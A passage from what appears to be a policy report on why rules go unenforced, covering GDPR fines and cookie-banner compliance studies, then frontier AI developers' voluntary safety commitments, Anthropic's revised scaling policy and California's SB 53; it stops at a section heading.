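Given Van Rooij's findings, compliance will probably decline somewhat, especially in searching for unlabelled videos, which costs money every day and which outsiders rarely see. Labels that providers build into their products should last longer. Countries that copy China's label rules shouldn't expect the same results from the rules alone, because few of their regulators can make an AI company wait for permission to launch.

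## Why do breaches of the GDPR persist despite high maximum fines?

Unlike China's AI rules, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows very large fines but doesn't usually require companies to get a regulator's permission before they launch a product. Since May 2018 it has covered most organisations that handle personal data about people in the EU. The maximum fine for serious breaches, such as using data without a valid legal basis, is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for lesser breaches, such as poor record-keeping, is half that.

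High maximum fines have not been enough to make large companies follow the GDPR closely. Regulators keep finding serious breaches at the largest technology companies, and most cookie banners still fail basic requirements.

### From complaint to decision

Each EU country has its own data protection authority (Germany has several). When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU office takes the lead. Google, Meta and TikTok all have that office in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads many of the biggest cases.

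If someone in Austria complains about Google, for example, the case can go through five stages:

1. The Austrian authority receives the complaint and passes it to the DPC.
2. The DPC investigates, hears Google's side and writes a draft decision.
3. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object.
4. If the DPC rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a vote, usually within about two months.
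5. The DPC issues the final decision, which Google can challenge in court.

The GDPR sets deadlines for the objections and the vote but none for the investigation, which can take years. Authorities also follow their own national procedures, so they may disagree about what counts as a valid complaint or which documents the complainant can see.

In September 2026, after an inquiry lasting more than six years, the DPC fined Google €403 million for how it handled users' location data between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Google then challenged the fine in court (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026), so it may not pay for years, if at all.

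Even an immediate payment would have come about eight years after the breaches began. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a €403 million fine due in eight years would have been equivalent to about €188 million when the breaches began. The fine was also far below the maximum of 4% of annual revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and 4% of that is $14 billion, roughly 30 times the fine.

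### Fines imposed and fines paid

European regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to a yearly survey by the law firm DLA Piper, reported in Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. The *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts Ireland's share at €4.04 billion, France's at €1.1 billion and Luxembourg's at €747 million, so these three countries account for more than four-fifths of the total. Nearly all of Luxembourg's share is one fine on Amazon.

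The other authorities also issue fines, but most are small. The table uses 2025 figures from PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report*.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |

Even the French average is misleading, because fines of €325 million on Google and €150 million on the clothing retailer Shein made up 98% of the total. Ireland imposed about €531 million in the same year, including a single fine of €530 million on TikTok. These three fines came to more than four-fifths of the value of all fines that European regulators imposed in 2025. A large technology company may therefore face a real risk of a big fine, but a medium-sized website is unlikely to be fined, and any fine it did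 receive would probably be modest.

Most GDPR cases end without a fine. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, published in January 2025, uses official figures for 2018 to 2023. noyb, a Vienna privacy group that files many complaints itself, blames data protection authorities that drag cases out for years and then settle or dismiss them.

The chance that a company gets fined for a breach could be higher or lower than 1.3%. Some complaints reveal no breach, and others end when the company deletes someone's data or answers a request it had ignored. But the figure also leaves out every breach that nobody complained about, so the chance is probably much lower for breaches that visitors rarely notice.

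Authorities also have far more complaints than they can investigate in depth. The DPC received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, up 45% in a year, and concluded 11,734, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. It completed four large inquiries. More money may help, but it doesn't automatically lead to fines. PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities* reports that the Dutch authority imposed only €1.98 million in fines in 2023, although its budget had risen by 62% in four years to €37 million.

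By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million, or 0.4%, of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines issued by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm a fine before the company owes it, and an appeal can delay confirmation for years.

Two recent rulings on very large fines went mostly against the companies. A Luxembourg court upheld the Amazon fine in March 2025. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine, but told the DPC to reconsider its order that TikTok stop sending Europeans' data to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). That order could affect TikTok's business more than the fine. Courts reduced or overturned some earlier fines. In 2020 a German court cut a fine on the telecoms company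 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000, and an Austrian court overturned an €18 million fine on the postal service.

An unpaid fine can still influence a company. Meta's Irish arm has set aside €4 billion for fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). A company normally makes such a provision when it thinks it will probably have to pay, and the provision immediately reduces its reported profit. Delay makes these fines cheaper, but Meta evidently doesn't expect to avoid paying them.

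### How many cookie banners follow the rules?

Cookie banners show how ordinary companies behave, because anyone can inspect them. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use some cookies to follow people from site to site. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for these cookies, and the GDPR defines valid consent. National authorities have added detailed guidance, and most say that refusing must be as easy as accepting. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box is not consent.

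Early studies found low compliance. In 2020 Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites whose consent banners came from five large suppliers, and found that about 12% met three minimum conditions. Only 13% had a reject button on the first screen, and 56% had pre-ticked boxes. Two years later, Bollinger and colleagues found at least one potential violation on about 95% of nearly 30,000 websites. Their study also looked for less visible problems, such as wrongly described cookies, so the higher figure doesn't show that compliance had got worse.

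Reject buttons have since become much more common. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, checked 254,148 websites in 31 countries. Two-thirds had a banner, and 45% of the banners had a reject button on the first screen. Of the banners that let visitors tick individual purposes on that screen, 17% had boxes already ticked. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison with 2020, but the improvement is fairly clear.

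Still, only 15% of banners passed a compliance test that required accept and reject buttons of similar prominence on the first screen, no pre-ticked boxes, and a way to choose between purposes. Even this figure is generous, because the test did not check whether the site respected the visitor's choice.

In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) give the best picture of how compliance changed over time. They used web archives to reconstruct how 11,364 European websites looked at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites where they found a banner throughout, the share that let visitors either accept or reject cookies rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the archives missed about half of all banners and the detection software overlooked roughly a third of those without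 a reject option.

Countries rank differently in the two studies, partly because Dimova and colleagues looked only for a reject option. They also counted each country's regulatory cases about cookies.

| Country | Cookie cases found | National guidance on banners | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Banners passing the three-part test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 15 | Yes | 61% | 17% |
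| Spain | 74 | Yes | 43% | 28% |
| Slovakia | None | No | 43% | 25% |
| France | 43 | Yes | 42% | 23% |
| Poland | 2 | No | 20% | 10% |
| Slovenia | None | No | 18% | 3% |

How compliant Danish websites appear depends heavily on how compliance is measured. Most have a reject button, but they tend to make it less prominent than the accept button, much as Chinese game companies published their loot box odds where few players would look.

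### Did the French fines change behaviour?

Nouwens and colleagues found no measurable link between a country's history of fines and its compliance rate. Compliance was only 2.8 percentage points higher where the regulator had issued guidance. Dimova and colleagues, by contrast, found that compliance correlated with both the number of cases (0.42) and guidance (0.62), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

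Neither comparison settles the question. Countries that care more about privacy may have both active regulators and better banners. A fine in one country can also improve banners in others. In December 2021 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google and Meta because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them. Google then changed its banner across the EU, so comparing banners in France with those in Germany would understate the fine's effect.

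The French data from before and after the fines are more informative. Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more French websites had a reject option by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies, or when the grace period ended in March 2021. This timing suggests French website operators took the rule seriously only once they saw someone punished for breaking it, as American paper mills apparently did. But the French trend is based on only 81 websites, and one member of the team works for the CNIL.

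The CNIL's own measurements are consistent with this. Its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) found that, among the 1,000 most popular websites in France, the share that set more than six third-party cookies before the visitor made any choice fell from 24% in January 2021 to 12% in August 2022. The share that set none rose from 20% to 29%. The study had no comparison group, so changes in web browsers or the advertising industry could explain some of the fall.

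Besides fining a few large companies, the CNIL checked 125 organisations online and ordered 94 of them to comply, then closed those cases once the websites had fixed the problem. Warnings without fines had no detectable effect on American paper mills. The French orders may have worked better because a missing button is easy to add and easy to check for, and because the fines on Google and others had made the threat of a fine believable.

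MLex reports that, in the CNIL's surveys, the share of people who actively manage or refuse cookies roughly doubled after the 2020 guidelines, to around 40%, and then stayed fairly stable. This share reflects the law's purpose better than a count of buttons on cookie banners, though it depends on people reporting their own habits accurately.

The French authority could act quickly because it used the ePrivacy rules, which have no lead authority, so it didn't have to wait for Ireland. It began enforcement in April 2021 and fined Google nine months later. Google's Irish fine for misusing location data took more than six years. The location case was more complicated, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

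Private groups can apply pressure as well. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb targeted 500 websites that used OneTrust's cookie banners, and contacted their owners before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% had fixed their problems, according to Dimova and colleagues. Many owners who had ignored the general risk of a fine apparently responded to the threat of a complaint about their own website.

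### The trackers that came back

Websites first reacted to the GDPR more strongly than its enforcement justified. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that provided them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Many of these companies track visitors. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of them for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, though some effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

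The obvious explanation is that fear of the fines faded. Nouwens and colleagues point out that the GDPR hardly changed what websites had to do about cookies, so the rush to comply in 2018 probably came from panic about the new fines. Regulators then took little action on online tracking for several years, and website owners may have concluded that the law was less dangerous than they had feared. The Israeli parents may have reached a similar conclusion about lateness when they learned that the fine was only 10 shekels.

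Another possible explanation is that some websites removed trackers while they sorted out their contracts and consent forms, then restored them legally. A list of the outside companies a website uses doesn't show whether it had valid permission to use them. But few consent banners met basic requirements in the years that followed, so many websites probably lacked valid permission.

### Why the breaches continue

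A low chance of punishment matters more because websites gain from breaking the rules. In four studies that Nouwens and colleagues review, leaving the reject button off the first screen raised the share of visitors who accepted tracking by 13 to 30 percentage points.

Suppose a news website shows its cookie banner 50 million times a year and earns half a cent more each time a visitor accepts. If removing the reject button raises acceptance by 20 percentage points, the site gains 10 million acceptances and €50,000 a year. With a fine of €100,000, close to the German average, the yearly chance of being fined would have to exceed 50% before restoring the button saved the site money. The maximum fine of 4% of turnover doesn't affect this decision, because the owner has no reason to expect a fine near that level.

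National incentives could explain the slow cases against big technology companies, which employ many people in Ireland and pay a lot of tax there. Meta's Irish arm alone had a corporation tax charge of €478 million in its latest accounts. The Irish authority has also been more lenient than its counterparts wanted. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, and raised this to €225 million in 2021 after the EDPB intervened. It had not planned to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the EDPB's decision led to a fine of €1.2 billion in 2023.

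These cases don't prove that Ireland was protecting its economy. Its regulator may have thought that an order to stop the transfers was enough, and the fines go to the Irish state. More importantly, this explanation can't account for the cookie banners on Polish or Slovenian websites, which their national authorities can act against without Ireland.

Unclear rules probably play some part. The French authority treats closing a consent banner as a refusal, while the Swedish one does not. The Danish authority says a green accept button is an unfair nudge, but few other authorities have a view on colour. Italian guidance discourages giving "accept" and "reject" equal places on the first screen. A company that runs one website across Europe could reasonably struggle to satisfy every authority.

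The ban on pre-ticked boxes is clear, but some websites still break it. In the Netherlands, 40% of the banners with tick boxes on the first screen had at least one optional box already ticked. That was the highest share in Europe, even though the Dutch regulator has issued guidance. Pre-ticked boxes have become rarer since 2020, so clear rules probably help, but they don't remove the incentive to cheat.

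Many website owners may trust their supplier. Two-thirds of banners come from specialist companies, and the choice of supplier explained about 18% of the variation in compliance, far more than guidance did. Of the banners from Shopify, an online shopping platform, 65% passed the three-part test, compared with 17% for Usercentrics and 8% for CookieYes, the two most widely used suppliers. An owner who pays for a banner advertised as GDPR-compliant may not know that it falls short.

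Regulators could therefore achieve a lot by putting pressure on a few suppliers. If every banner from Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust had passed the test, the overall rate would have risen from 15% to about 35%. This is an upper estimate, because website owners can change a supplier's default settings or switch to a less strict supplier. Dimova and colleagues doubt that suppliers have driven much of the improvement so far, since banners with and without a supplier improved at similar times. Suppliers may have a lot of influence but little reason to use it, because their customers often want more people to accept cookies.

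Breaches persist mainly because punishment is rare and tracking is profitable. Both reasons apply to small websites as well as large companies, and they are consistent with how compliance improved in France after the fines. Irish delays and conflicting guidance make breaches worse, but many websites would probably break the rules even without these problems.

### What cookie studies miss

Cookie banners are arguably a poor test of the GDPR as a whole, because websites profit directly from bad banners, while many of the law's other duties cost little or serve the company's own interests. Keeping customer data secure, for example, also protects a company from thieves.

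The GDPR has changed companies' formal procedures. Many have appointed privacy officers, although researchers disagree about how much those officers influence products. Organisations must normally report a data breach within 72 hours if it could put people at risk. Authorities received an average of 443 such reports a day in the year to January 2026, up 22%, which could reflect better compliance, more attacks, or both. People can also demand a copy of their data or ask a company to delete it, and regulators receive thousands of complaints a year about such requests.

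Some changes also come long before a fine. Google had already made several changes to how it handles users' data by the time the DPC fined it, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The inquiry may have prompted some of these changes, in which case it had an effect sooner than the six-year wait for a penalty suggests. More than 160 countries now have privacy laws, many similar to the GDPR, so a company may change its practices worldwide rather than only in Europe.

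Outsiders can count cookie banners much more easily than they can check whether a company has deleted old data or limited what its staff can see. Compliance with these less visible duties could be better than with the cookie rules, because breaking them brings less profit, or it could be worse, because nobody is likely to notice.

### Faster cases, looser rules

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, the lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept and when each side can comment. It lets authorities close simple cases early if the company fixes the problem.

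If these deadlines had applied to the Google inquiry, the DPC would have had to produce a draft by about mid-2022. But the regulation doesn't shorten court appeals, so it won't do much about unpaid fines, and it doesn't give authorities more staff. An authority that can't meet the deadlines might open fewer large inquiries or settle more cases. The AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for general-purpose models, which avoids disputes between national authorities over those models.

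The EU may also loosen the rules themselves. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI on such data and revise the cookie rules. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the position for weakening data protection.

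The changes are not yet law, because governments still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups remained far apart in early October and that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules.

One part of the Commission's proposal could help with enforcement by letting people set their cookie preferences once in the browser, which would then send them to every website. Dimova and colleagues support the idea because it would replace thousands of different banners with one standard signal. Regulators could oversee the design of the choice by supervising only a few browser makers, much as Chinese regulators reach small developers through app stores. But websites would still have to obey the signal, and it is harder for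 a visitor to notice a website ignoring it than a button missing from a banner.

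## How well have frontier AI developers kept voluntary safety commitments?

Before California or the EU regulated frontier developers, many promised governments that they would test their models, protect them from theft and publish safety plans. No regulator could fine a company for breaking these promises, so how well developers kept them gives some idea of what they do when the expected penalty is zero.

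### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that would let a thief run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

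The White House attached no penalties to the voluntary commitments and set up no monitoring, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul, this time with a deadline, and a few more signed later. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. But the companies chose their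 own thresholds, and again nobody could penalise them for breaking their promises.

Most of the resulting frameworks use "if-then" rules. If a model reaches a certain capability, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before going further.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence in the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so it was often hard to tell what a promise required.

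OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect what the companies would have done anyway. The study has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison.

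Companies did best on content provenance, which means marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace their origin. The average score was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks automatically. The other half averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the scores it describes for individual companies average 17%. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names the same two commitments as the best and worst kept.

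Individual indicators vary even more:

| Promise | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The promises that every company kept took little money or effort. Developers want customers to know what their models can do, and all 16 companies earned the point for a forum by belonging to the same government-run consortium. Marking content was also fairly easy, because the industry had already developed a shared technical standard. Protecting model weights from a determined thief is expensive, and customers can't see whether a company does it. As with the American pollution laws, companies seem to have done more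 where compliance was easy or useful to them.

### What public evidence can miss

As with New York's missing bias audits, the lack of a public document doesn't prove a breach, and only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. The problem is clearest for security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. If 12 of the 16 companies protected their weights well but only four of them explained how, the study would find only those four. For each security indicator, however, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

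Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it also did something that undermined that step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also left out leaks and news reports, so they could not have caught a company that published a good policy and ignored it.

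Some companies scored low without breaking a promise. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best models of the time, such as GPT-4, so a company with weaker models could sign it and take on almost no obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The study scored every company's flagship model, whether or not the commitments covered it. A few signatories mostly didn't develop models, so they had few model weights to protect.

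### Twelve safety frameworks compared

The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit are easier to assess as documents because the commitments in them are public. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. A practice the framework never mentions scores 0%, a moderately detailed commitment scores 50%, and "we may consider" scores less than "we will".

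Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are this low partly because the standard is so demanding. Airlines and nuclear plants developed their practices over decades, and Stelling and colleagues call their own criteria aspirational.

A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 10% on two equally important criteria and another scored 20% and 60%, they would average 45% and 40%. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 70%. Across the study's actual criteria, such a company would score 54%, triple the median.

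The gap between the median and the best existing commitments combined is widest for governance, which includes audits, risk officers and board oversight. The median is 20%, while the best commitments combined reach 75%. Banks have long had risk committees, so most developers could probably adopt stronger governance if they wanted to. For risk analysis, even the best commitments combined reach only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this well for AI.

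The 54% figure shows that stronger promises are possible, but not that a company could keep all of them. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise strict safeguards, because it may never have to apply them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, though readers can check for favouritism because the reasoning behind every score is published. Most importantly, the study doesn't measure whether companies kept their promises.

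### When wording is too loose to break

A developer can disappoint people who trusted its promises by breaking a promise, by rewriting it before it requires anything burdensome, or by wording it so loosely that nothing would count as a breach. The evidence for each is different, though critics often treat all three as broken promises.

To show that a developer broke its framework, an outsider would normally have to prove that a model crossed a threshold, that the company lacked the safeguards it had promised for that threshold, and that the framework required a specific response. Vague wording can make any of these impossible to prove. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most of the commitments to pause use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". OpenAI's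 framework lets its leaders make all final decisions, including whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards.

A threshold that depends on competitors' models is even harder to cross. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible. If a competitor's model that could help someone carry out an attack is already available, a developer with this wording could release a model that could help with the same attack without crossing its threshold.

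Loose wording can be unintentional. Anthropic (2026) says its own thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, outsiders probably couldn't either.

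Anthropic nevertheless applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much the same that year, when their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. These are probably the best examples of frameworks changing what companies do. But Anthropic says it could afford these safeguards, so these cases don't show what a developer would do if its framework required safeguards it couldn't afford.

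### Missed deadlines and missing reports

The clearest breaches are missed publication deadlines. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that agreed in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they had never signed the Seoul commitments.

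In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally describes a model's tests and risks. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow through, because xAI had promised in its framework to share its test results. Even this case is not entirely clear, because the framework was still a draft.

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers agreed to let government experts test models before release. They set no firm date, so a company that hadn't yet given access could say it still intended to. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

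### Rewriting a promise before it binds

Several revisions to voluntary frameworks replaced definite commitments with looser or more distant ones. Companies can legitimately change these frameworks, and sometimes should, because a threshold written in 2023 may make little sense for a model built in 2026. The xAI and Google DeepMind examples below come from Stelling and colleagues. The Anthropic example comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

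| Company and date of change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, August 2025 | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts would test safeguards | No commitment to outside tests of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold for speeding up AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate | Threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
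| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Named three councils that could review decisions | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work would require a written case that its risks were acceptable | Threshold raised to a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one; no firm promise to write such a case |

xAI's draft framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. Formally, xAI only revised a draft, but removing a limit after its model had passed it comes close to breaking a promise.

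Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly explained its changes, according to Stelling and colleagues. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company learned that an old threshold was wrong or just found it inconvenient. Internal practice may have stayed the same or become stricter while the public text got weaker.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause unilaterally if necessary. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

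Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety. Third, it might be impossible for one company to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, a RAND report concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

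These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. The company says this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world more dangerous depends on how much a pause would change what competitors do. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls from five points to four. The pause increases the danger only if the other four respond by adding more than one extra point between them, perhaps because they win the paused company's customers or no longer benefit from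 its safety research. That could happen, but Anthropic offers no estimate. Anthropic would also lose a lot of money by pausing, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to want evidence.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, a footnote also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct this impression, and some people have lost trust in its promises as a result.

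By its own account, Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause without ever having broken it. It also kept its existing safeguards. In place of the pause, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Independent experts must review these reports in some cases, but Anthropic's models as of February 2026 did not yet require such a review.

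Williams and Freund at first criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, but later became more positive about the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than retaining a promise that won't be honored. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a very burdensome response. A company that can continue after reporting a high risk has less reason to hide it. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a worrying report would attract much less attention than a broken promise to pause. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

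### Other developers' promises to pause

Williams and Freund worried that competitors would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic and three competitors, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Some of the competitors' changes came before Anthropic's decision. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to 3 June. According to these reviewers, OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind's no longer contains an effective commitment to pause.

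The companies' reasons overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes all four, notes that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind says it balances safety with innovation. The reviewers reply that if every company may relax its standards when its competitors do, standards can only fall. That is a real danger, but such commitments could also raise standards. Anthropic, for example, has promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

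Anthropic got the Index's highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are less reliable than the Index's finding about pauses, because reviewers could weigh the 37 indicators as they liked, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

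In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would stop only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of them has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so for now it would be very hard to show that any of them had broken its word.

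## What has happened since safety commitments became legal duties?

A developer that broke a voluntary safety commitment risked criticism but no fine. That changed in California on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and in the EU on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to penalise providers of general-purpose AI models. By early December 2026, neither had announced a penalty under these laws, but California had sued OpenAI under older laws, and the EU was preparing its first formal investigations.

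### How SB 53 works in practice

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This improves on the voluntary system, under which xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks without clearly explaining why. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

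Developers report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services and don't have to tell the public. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. His office seems to have expected technical cases. In late 2025 it announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

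New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, with a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations than for a first one. A developer that has already been penalized therefore has more to lose from another violation, somewhat like the American plants that regulators class as high priority violators. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but its duties were not due to start until January 2027, so only California has an American enforcement record so far.

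### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

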